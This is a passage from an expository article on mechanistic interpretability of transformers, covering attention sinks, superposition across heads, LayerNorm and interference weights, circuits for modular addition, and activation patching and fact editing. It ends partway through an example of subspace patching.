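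Softmax creates another difficulty when a head has nothing useful to do. As the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains, the head's attention shares must still add up to one. Much of the attention very often goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how this works as a gate. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. If the first token gets 0.9 of the attention, the output is about a tenth of what it would be if the other tokens shared all the attention.

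The idea that softmax causes this has some mathematical support. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model should act only after a particular trigger. Any one-layer softmax model that comes close to solving the task must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token wherever it should not act. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the same task without a sink. The paper also describes an earlier finding that a head in Llama 2-7B is active on code but puts its attention on a sink when reading ordinary prose. That head closely resembles the news-and-Python head that Shlegeris imagined, with the two kinds of text swapped.

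Sinks take up a large part of the attention in ordinary models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the smallest GPT-2 on short texts of prose, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text put 56 per cent of their attention on the first position. Blanking out the first token's embedding made no real difference, but replacing the first position's position vector with the second's cut the figure to under 2 per cent.

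They traced the effect to three parts of the model. The first MLP layer turns the first position vector into a vector with a few extremely large values. The key weights pick up those values, which line up with the query bias, a constant that the head adds to every query. The first position therefore gets a high score from every later position, whatever its token is. A table of token pairs wouldn't show this score, yet every ordinary token has to compete with it. Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that models without one or another of these parts still have sinks, so the same mechanism may not explain the sinks in another model. Giving heads an explicit alternative doesn't reliably stop them from using the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a learnable sink to each head, but many heads continued to use the first token, and the final design left the addition out.

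### Computations spread across heads

Attention heads may also share tasks rather than each having its own. For example, if one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it makes errors that a second head can cancel. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on more of these conflicting skip-trigrams than the models had heads. Each skip-trigram ended up spread over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition and warned that studying a head in isolation can be misleading.

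The toy model's interpretation is open to question. In a later two-head version, one head made a general prediction and the other cancelled it where it was wrong. That could be a sensible division of labour rather than a sign that the model had too few heads. Either way, one head's tables, read alone, would show predictions that the whole model doesn't make.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported what they considered moderate evidence for superposition across heads in a larger model, an 18-layer transformer. They trained a sparse substitute for one attention layer and let each of its 100,000 features move information through any mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. In another experiment, a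 sparse autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, which suggests that some attention features span layers as well. They presented all of this as preliminary, but it helps to explain why later attempts to split up a model's weights allow one component to span several heads.

Work on bracket matching makes single heads look even less dependable. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can recognise properly nested brackets even when one layer's attention pattern is nearly random. They also found that ordinary training produced very different solutions to the same task. So a messy pattern in one head doesn't necessarily mean that the model has failed to learn the rule, and what the model computes may not depend on an orderly pattern when one appears.

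### Freezing the attention pattern

Researchers usually get around softmax by holding the attention patterns fixed at their values on one input, as Elhage and colleagues did. The rest of an attention-only model is linear, so each earlier token then makes a definite contribution to a prediction.

Shlegeris's model shows what this leaves out. On ACQ, head 1 attends fully to C and head 2 attends fully to A. With these patterns frozen, C gets all the credit for predicting T and A gets none. Replacing C with D in the frozen model correctly changes the prediction to F. But replacing A with B leaves the prediction at T, because head 1 still attends to the second position. The real model predicts F after this change, because the first letter determines which head acts.

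Allowing the attention to vary slightly doesn't solve this. The rate at which a share changes with its own score is $A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})$, which is almost zero when the share is close to 0 or 1. A gradient taken through the softmax on ACQ would therefore also attribute almost nothing to A. Elhage and colleagues expected the same problem with induction heads that put nearly all their attention on one token.

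Researchers still commonly freeze attention patterns because doing so makes the rest of the computation much simpler. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) freeze them to trace how features affect one another in image-generating models. They keep the recorded attention probabilities, replace the MLP layers with sparse substitutes, and add back the substitutes' errors so that the output on the recorded input stays the same. Their graphs show which earlier features reached a later one through attention, but not why the model attended there.

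For some prompts, a researcher mainly wants to know why the model attended to one position rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with "B". With attention patterns held fixed, the explanation was that the letter B in the list of options had raised the logit of "B". This is true, but the same kind of explanation would fit if the model had chosen A or C. Kamath and colleagues then decomposed the attention scores into interactions between features, which revealed features marking the correct answer. However, each score concerns only one pair of positions, so they still had to compare positions by hand to find out why the others had received less attention.

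## How MLP layers, normalisation and the shared residual stream obscure the weights

Freezing the attention patterns makes an attention-only model linear, but an ordinary language model also has MLP layers and normalisation, which stay nonlinear. It has many more layers, and they all write to the same residual stream.

### Counting connections through the residual stream

Virtual weights connect every pair of layers in a transformer, not only neighbouring ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so it has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 66 × 12 × 12 = 9,504 pairs of heads, and each pair can interact through the later head's queries, keys or values. Each layer also has 3,072 MLP neurons, so 66 × 3,072², or about 623 million, virtual weights connect neurons in different layers. That is five times the model's 124 million parameters. A model twice as deep would have 276 pairs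 of layers, roughly four times as many.

The number of longer routes grows even faster. At each layer, information travelling from a token to the logits can pass through one of the 12 heads or bypass them all. With 13 options at each of 12 layers, there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, even without the MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues found that two-head paths hardly mattered in their two-layer model, but speculated that such paths are much more important in larger models.

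Inspecting the stream itself is no easier, since its individual coordinates mean nothing on their own. Many more neurons also write to the stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have written to it.

Some components may free up space in the residual stream by erasing what others wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. If a neuron in layer 1 writes 1 along some direction, and a neuron in layer 5 reads it and writes −0.9 along the same direction, only 0.1 remains. A neuron in layer 9 that reads the direction with a weight of 2 then receives 0.2. The virtual weight from layer 1 to layer 9 is still 2, so it overstates the total effect tenfold.

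### Neurons with thresholds

An MLP neuron can make the effect of one feature depend on another. Take a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5),$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the current word is "bank" and $x_2$ measures how much the text has been about rivers. Because of the negative bias, neither feature activates the neuron when each has a value of 1 and appears alone.

| $x_2$ | Output when $x_1 = 0$ | Output when $x_1 = 1$ | Effect of $x_1$ |
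|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The weight on $x_1$ is 1 in every row, but the effect of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1. With two labelled inputs, a reader can work this out from the weights and the bias. A real neuron reads from a residual stream that may carry thousands of features, and whether any one of them affects the neuron's output depends on the total of all the others.

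In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse substitute whose features are easier to label. One feature fires strongly only on line breaks in repeated blocks of code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention with nearly the opposite effect, and the two add up to a roughly constant value. Those weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The feature gets most of its excitation from code-related words through attention, and large negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from firing on those. The researchers had to record the feature's inputs on actual text to find this out.

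Ignoring the ReLUs gave the wrong answer for InceptionV1's boundary detectors, but researchers could still examine the labelled intermediate neurons. This is seldom possible in language models. Elhage and colleagues had much less success labelling neurons in these models, except for some about 5 per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

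Ignoring the nonlinearity also discards more of the computation. If the neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small were linear, the layer's two weight matrices could be replaced by a single 768 × 768 matrix, with about 590,000 numbers instead of 4.7 million. The "bank" neuron would output −1.5 whenever both features were absent, which is nearly always the case in most text. Thousands of neurons that should be inactive would write to the stream at once, and the next layer would read the result. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out more generally that a stack of linear layers can be described with no more parameters than one layer, whereas nonlinear layers are harder to compress this way.

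The weights are still useful on either side of the nonlinearity. In a one-layer model, they specify how much each token pushes a neuron towards its threshold. In the last MLP layer of any model, they specify how an active neuron changes the logits, apart from the final normalisation.

### Dividing by the size of the whole vector

Most transformers normalise the residual stream each time a layer reads it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which computes

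$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. The learned vector $\gamma$ rescales each coordinate separately, and $\beta$ is a learned bias. Researchers can fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the neighbouring weights. That division depends on the whole vector, so it differs from one input and position to the next.

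The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 7, −7) both have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 5. After normalisation, a later component that reads the first coordinate with a weight of 3 receives 3 from the first vector and 0.6 from the second, although the original coordinate and the weight are the same in both cases. Rescaling can also determine whether a neuron fires. If the "bank" neuron's two inputs are both 1 and are then divided by 2, they add up to 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5.

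On any one input, a normalisation step scales every path through it by the same factor, so the paths' relative sizes stay meaningful. Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers are not easy to compare, because each set has its own scaling factors.

According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), interpretability researchers commonly complain that LayerNorm "completely breaks things". In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much it distorts one common calculation, the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small on the logit of the correct next token. They estimated this effect using the $\sigma$ recorded on each input, then found the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing $\sigma$. The estimates were off by 49 per cent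 of the average size of the true effect, because removing a head also changes $\sigma$, which everything else is divided by. Even the estimates used a $\sigma$ from running the model, which someone with only the weights would not have.

LayerNorm can make a neuron important even when its weights make it look useless. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium contains a few neurons with large output weights that change all the logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the weights suggest that these neurons do nothing. But a large output also increases $\sigma$, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, one neuron at a time, the model's loss rose. The same change had no effect in a version of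 the model without LayerNorm. Part of that difference may come from fine-tuning, since the neurons also mattered less in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place.

They made the version without LayerNorm by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one place at a time and training the model a little further after each replacement. Afterwards, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out text, compared with 3.01 for the control. Language models of this kind evidently don't need LayerNorm once they are trained, so it is the least fundamental of the obstacles here. However, the altered models are overconfident, and the largest one fails badly on a few unusual sequences. Reading their weights also reveals the circuits of a slightly different model from the one people wanted to understand.

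### Connections that exist only because space is short

Superposition also obscures the weights, even when the right features are known. Because the features' directions overlap, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of many others, so the virtual weights between unrelated features are rarely zero. Olah and colleagues, in their 2025 note on toy models, call these unwanted connections interference weights and suggest that they may be the fundamental bottleneck for analysing a model's circuits globally.

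The size of the overlap is easy to estimate for random directions. Take two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the dot product has a typical size of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

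In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the dot product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.036. If a component reads one direction in a stream that represents 50,000 features in random directions, about 280 unrelated features will have weights larger than 0.1 in absolute value by chance. A real connection with a weight of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from these.

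Interference between features stays manageable when the model runs because few features are active at once. If 100 unrelated features are active with a value of 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36. With all 50,000 active, the interference would be around 8. A person who reads the full list of weights sees all 50,000 at once, including combinations that never occur when the model runs.

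Trained directions aren't random, and training can make the largest weights more misleading. An overlap between two features does little harm if they never occur together, so training does little to remove it. In one toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of features, and features from different sets never appeared together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

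No formula applied to the weights alone can separate real connections from interference, because the distinction depends on what the model is used for. Consider a virtual weight of 0.2 from a feature for French text to a feature for legal terms. The weight may improve predictions if the model processes French contracts, but it does nothing if the two features never occur together. Data on which features occur together can distinguish these cases. Olah and colleagues compared two toy models trained from different random starting points and found that the real weights agreed while the interference weights were independent. This comparison doesn't measure co-occurrence directly, but it requires a second training run on the same kind of data and a way to match features between the two models.

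Turner, Wu and Batson then found interference in their trained language model. To complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict the token "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the next token, the largest virtual weight favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly labelled feature can't explain the weight.

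The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and his co-authors estimated a weight's helpfulness by removing it and measuring how much the loss rose over a large amount of text. Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size, so a researcher can't just discard the small ones. But large weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the expected punctuation and character fragments, and those weights were helpful.

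Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but still left around 100 million weights in a one-layer model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. The researchers concluded that making the model readable would require finding better units than tokens and transcoder features, as well as removing interference.

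Filtering by co-occurrence also has drawbacks. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter may delete the connection responsible for the suppression. A weight that does nothing on the training data may also matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. They think alignment researchers can probably mostly ignore these weights, but say they are not fully convinced. A filtered set of weights describes the model's behaviour on data like the data used for filtering, so it loses some of the generality that made weights attractive.

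### A transformer that people did reverse-engineer

The best counterexample to all this is a small transformer that adds numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer models with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model they studied most closely learned to treat numbers as angles. It represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combines the angles of $a$ and $b$. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is then approximately

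$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 with $k = 14$ but −0.990 with $k = 35$, so adding the cosines makes the right answer stand out.

Much of this is visible in the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 frequencies had substantial size, and the model used five of them later on. They also multiplied the MLP's output weights by the unembedding matrix. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the product with an error of under 0.55 per cent of its size. The last token is always "=", so each head's attention scores reduce to a table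 with one entry per number, and these entries also follow a wave.

To show that the nonlinear MLP layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, they ran the model and projected its activations onto the ten directions. Those functions accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in each projection. Simple formulas also fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing the five frequencies from the logits made the model worse than chance, while removing all the others improved it. This evidence is thorough, but it describes what the MLP layer outputs, not how its weights produce that output, so Yip and colleagues describe the MLP as a remaining black box.

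Yip and colleagues opened this box in a related model that adds modulo 59 and always divides its attention equally between the two numbers. Each neuron there responds mainly to one frequency, with a phase $\phi$ that sets where its wave peaks, and its output weights have a phase of $2\phi$. The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

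In this formula, $k$ is the frequency expressed as an angle. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, so no single neuron computes the answer. Without the ReLU, the integral would be zero. Yip and colleagues used the weights to derive a meaningful limit on the error of this approximation without running the MLP on every input. Their result shows that MLP weights can be read in principle, even though the layer is nonlinear.

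The addition model avoids most of the difficulties of language models, though. It has only one layer, so no MLP layer reads from another, and Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm. Its ten important directions can fit in the 128-dimensional residual stream without overlapping. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so experiments on activations can test all of them.

The researchers also had a basis, the Fourier basis, in which the weights were simple. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be harder for other modular operations, some of which have no known formula to look for. Even for addition, the circuit can vary. Nanda and colleagues trained four more models from different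 random starting points, and these used the same algorithm with different frequencies. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

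## How activation patching works and what a patch shows

Researchers who study circuits in language models have relied heavily on activation patching, in which they replace an activation with its value from a run on another input. They do this because they cannot run a language model on every possible input, as Nanda and colleagues could with their addition network, and because a language model's weights are much harder to read.

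### Where the method came from

Activation patching comes partly from causal mediation analysis, which researchers also use to study medical treatments. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug then has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, called the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated a change to a language model's input as the drug and the model's neurons and attention heads as possible mediators.

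They studied gender bias in versions of GPT-2. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its old value. A model can process the same sentence under both conditions, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. In a related test on pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

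Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, developed a similar replacement, called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the sum at some location, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activations at that location with those from the input (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

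If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means each intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network. Geiger and his co-authors preferred this test to a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

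Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and restored one internal state at a time to its original value. They called this causal tracing.

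Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. They hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as they process the last token of its name.

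### A patch in numbers

Activation patching usually uses two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt). A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and the later layers recompute everything that depends on it.

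The logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To compare patches, researchers often normalise it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the full difference. The following numbers are invented.

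| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head A restored | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Corrupted, with head B restored | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Restoring head A moves the model more than halfway back to its preference on the clean prompt. Restoring head B scores nearly as well, but it only lowers the logit of "Rome" and does not raise that of "Paris". This could happen if the patch damaged the model generally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive and recommend checking the two answers' logits separately.

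A researcher usually repeats the third run for every head or layer, often at each token position, to map the model. The map shows only components that respond to what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can reveal components that handle the landmark, but not components that detect English, because both prompts are in English. Patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation would reveal the components that track language, but might miss those that recall the city.

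### Restoring and corrupting

The example above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. In the opposite procedure, noising, a researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

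The two can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Arrangement | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | C stays off, so A seems not to matter | C switches off, so A seems to matter |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | C switches on, so A seems to matter | C stays on, so A seems not to matter |

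The same is true of B. The "bank" neuron from the previous section is an AND arrangement when each of its two features is 0 or 1. Backup components create OR arrangements because they take over when another component fails.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved value already reflects the earlier steps. Someone who used only denoising might conclude that the neuron completes the phrase by itself.

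### What to put in an activation's place

Ablation can be seen as patching with a value that doesn't come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation takes the value from another input, as noising does. Heimersheim and Nanda think the mean is slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. They generally prefer matched prompts, which allow more precise comparisons and tend to keep activations closer to values the model normally produces.

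Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on one scale. They studied models that judge statements to be true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. Let $a$ be an activation on one statement, $a'$ its value on the partner statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

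A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, with an average of 3 over the whole dataset. For the true statement, mean ablation is a dose of −0.5 and zero ablation is a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. For the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2, so it exaggerates the signal it was supposed to remove. Two researchers may therefore disagree about the same neuron's importance because their ablation methods changed its activation by different amounts and in different directions.

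### How much the choices matter

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that the apparent location of factual recall changed with how the prompt was corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL, the model Meng and colleagues had studied, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they added noise to the subject, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was hardly visible. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

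They suspected that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information about the subject. They tested this in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, which uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some late heads copy the name they attend to, and on intact sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces an ordinary sentence with a different answer, and the heads attend to the other name. When noise is added to the second "John" instead, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the original activations of the earlier heads that guide them brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after the name swap but only 0.49 after noise.

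Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not conclude that noise inflates results. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. But the name experiment makes it hard to treat noise as a neutral way to hide a fact.

The output metric also affected the results. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right name. After the name swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. Restoring this head lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet the researchers' threshold for detection. They did detect the head using logit difference, which has no such floor. In the factual task with swapped subjects, the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of its middle tokens when the researchers measured probability, but only 1.22 times when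 they measured logit difference. The importance of the last token, which is central to Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, therefore depends partly on the metric.

Zhang and Nanda also tested restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done with MLP layers. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original study, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the separate layers' effects. A peak from such a window is evidence about the group and may not belong to any one layer in it. The choice of which name to corrupt also changed the result. Corrupting the second "John" usually revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the two earlier names revealed all three with almost every method.

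They recommend swapping tokens where possible, measuring logit difference, patching single layers before groups, and trying different tokens to corrupt. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference when metrics disagree, because components add to the residual stream and so contribute to the logits roughly linearly. Probability isn't linear. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent or from 30 to 76 per cent, depending on what the other components contribute. Accuracy has a similar problem, since the component that pushes the right answer into first place is credited with the whole improvement.

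Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts of the model, such as the residual stream at each layer, and moving to smaller ones. Narrow differences between prompts help identify what a component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher should use prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupt all the components outside it, and check that the behaviour persists.

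### What a patch establishes

A patch that changes the output is good evidence of a causal effect, because the researcher set the activation directly. But the evidence covers only one contrast between prompts, on inputs like those tested, with the rest of the run in a particular state. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, describes an activation that shifts the output as sufficient "in the target context". It also takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, which is too strong. If component C needs information from both A and B, restoring A without B changes nothing, even though A carries some of that information.

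A patch can't by itself show what the component computes. In the addition example, if the network stored 4 and 5 separately at the chosen location and added them only in a later layer, the replacement would still change the output to 12, and the test would succeed for every pair of inputs. This is a valid abstraction under Geiger and his co-authors' definition, because the stored values determine the sum, but it would be wrong to conclude that the first addition had already happened at that location. Patches in later layers could narrow down where it happens, and reading the weights between the two locations might show how.

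A component can also be important because it passes on information from somewhere else. Ordinary patching can give the same result whether component A affects the output only through component B or affects it directly while B strengthens the signal. *Path patching* helps to separate these cases by letting a replaced activation affect only one chosen later component. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the places where information takes effect during a run from the parameters that are its source. The middle layers found by causal tracing could be either, and Meng and colleagues needed a different kind of experiment to argue that facts are stored in those layers' weights.

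### Finding a fact and editing it

That experiment used a method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats the output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a vector $v$ when it receives a vector $k$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes $k$ from the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" and finds a $v$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

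$$W' = W + ab^T, \qquad \text{with } W'k = v,$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ so as to disturb other memories as little as possible. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where a fact has the largest tracing effect, as they should if tracing finds where that fact is stored. The test covered 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. An edit's success was how far it raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a fraction of the greatest possible increase. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7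 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

The result held for other editing methods, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues then made the editing task progressively more like tracing. In the closest version, they edited the model to give the right answer even when noise was added to the subject. Tracing became more informative, but it still explained only about an additional 3 per cent of the variation.

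The relationship between tracing results and edit success may be weak partly because edit success varied little. ROME achieved average scores above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last. Edits also succeeded far from the layers where tracing placed the fact, which makes it harder to treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

In the view of Hase and colleagues, tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up over many others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. This fits the success of edits across those layers, but it makes that success weak evidence about where the fact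 is stored. The weight-editing test that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 has the same limitation, because a predicted change in behaviour supports the account of a circuit only if similar edits elsewhere would not produce that change.

### Pathways that the patch creates

Since features need not line up with whole components, researchers also patch single directions. Let $h$ be a component's activation vector in the run they want to change, $h'$ its vector in the other run, and $u$ a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

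$$h + (u\cdot h' - u\cdot h)\,u.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Its toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output with weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so it outputs $x$ through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

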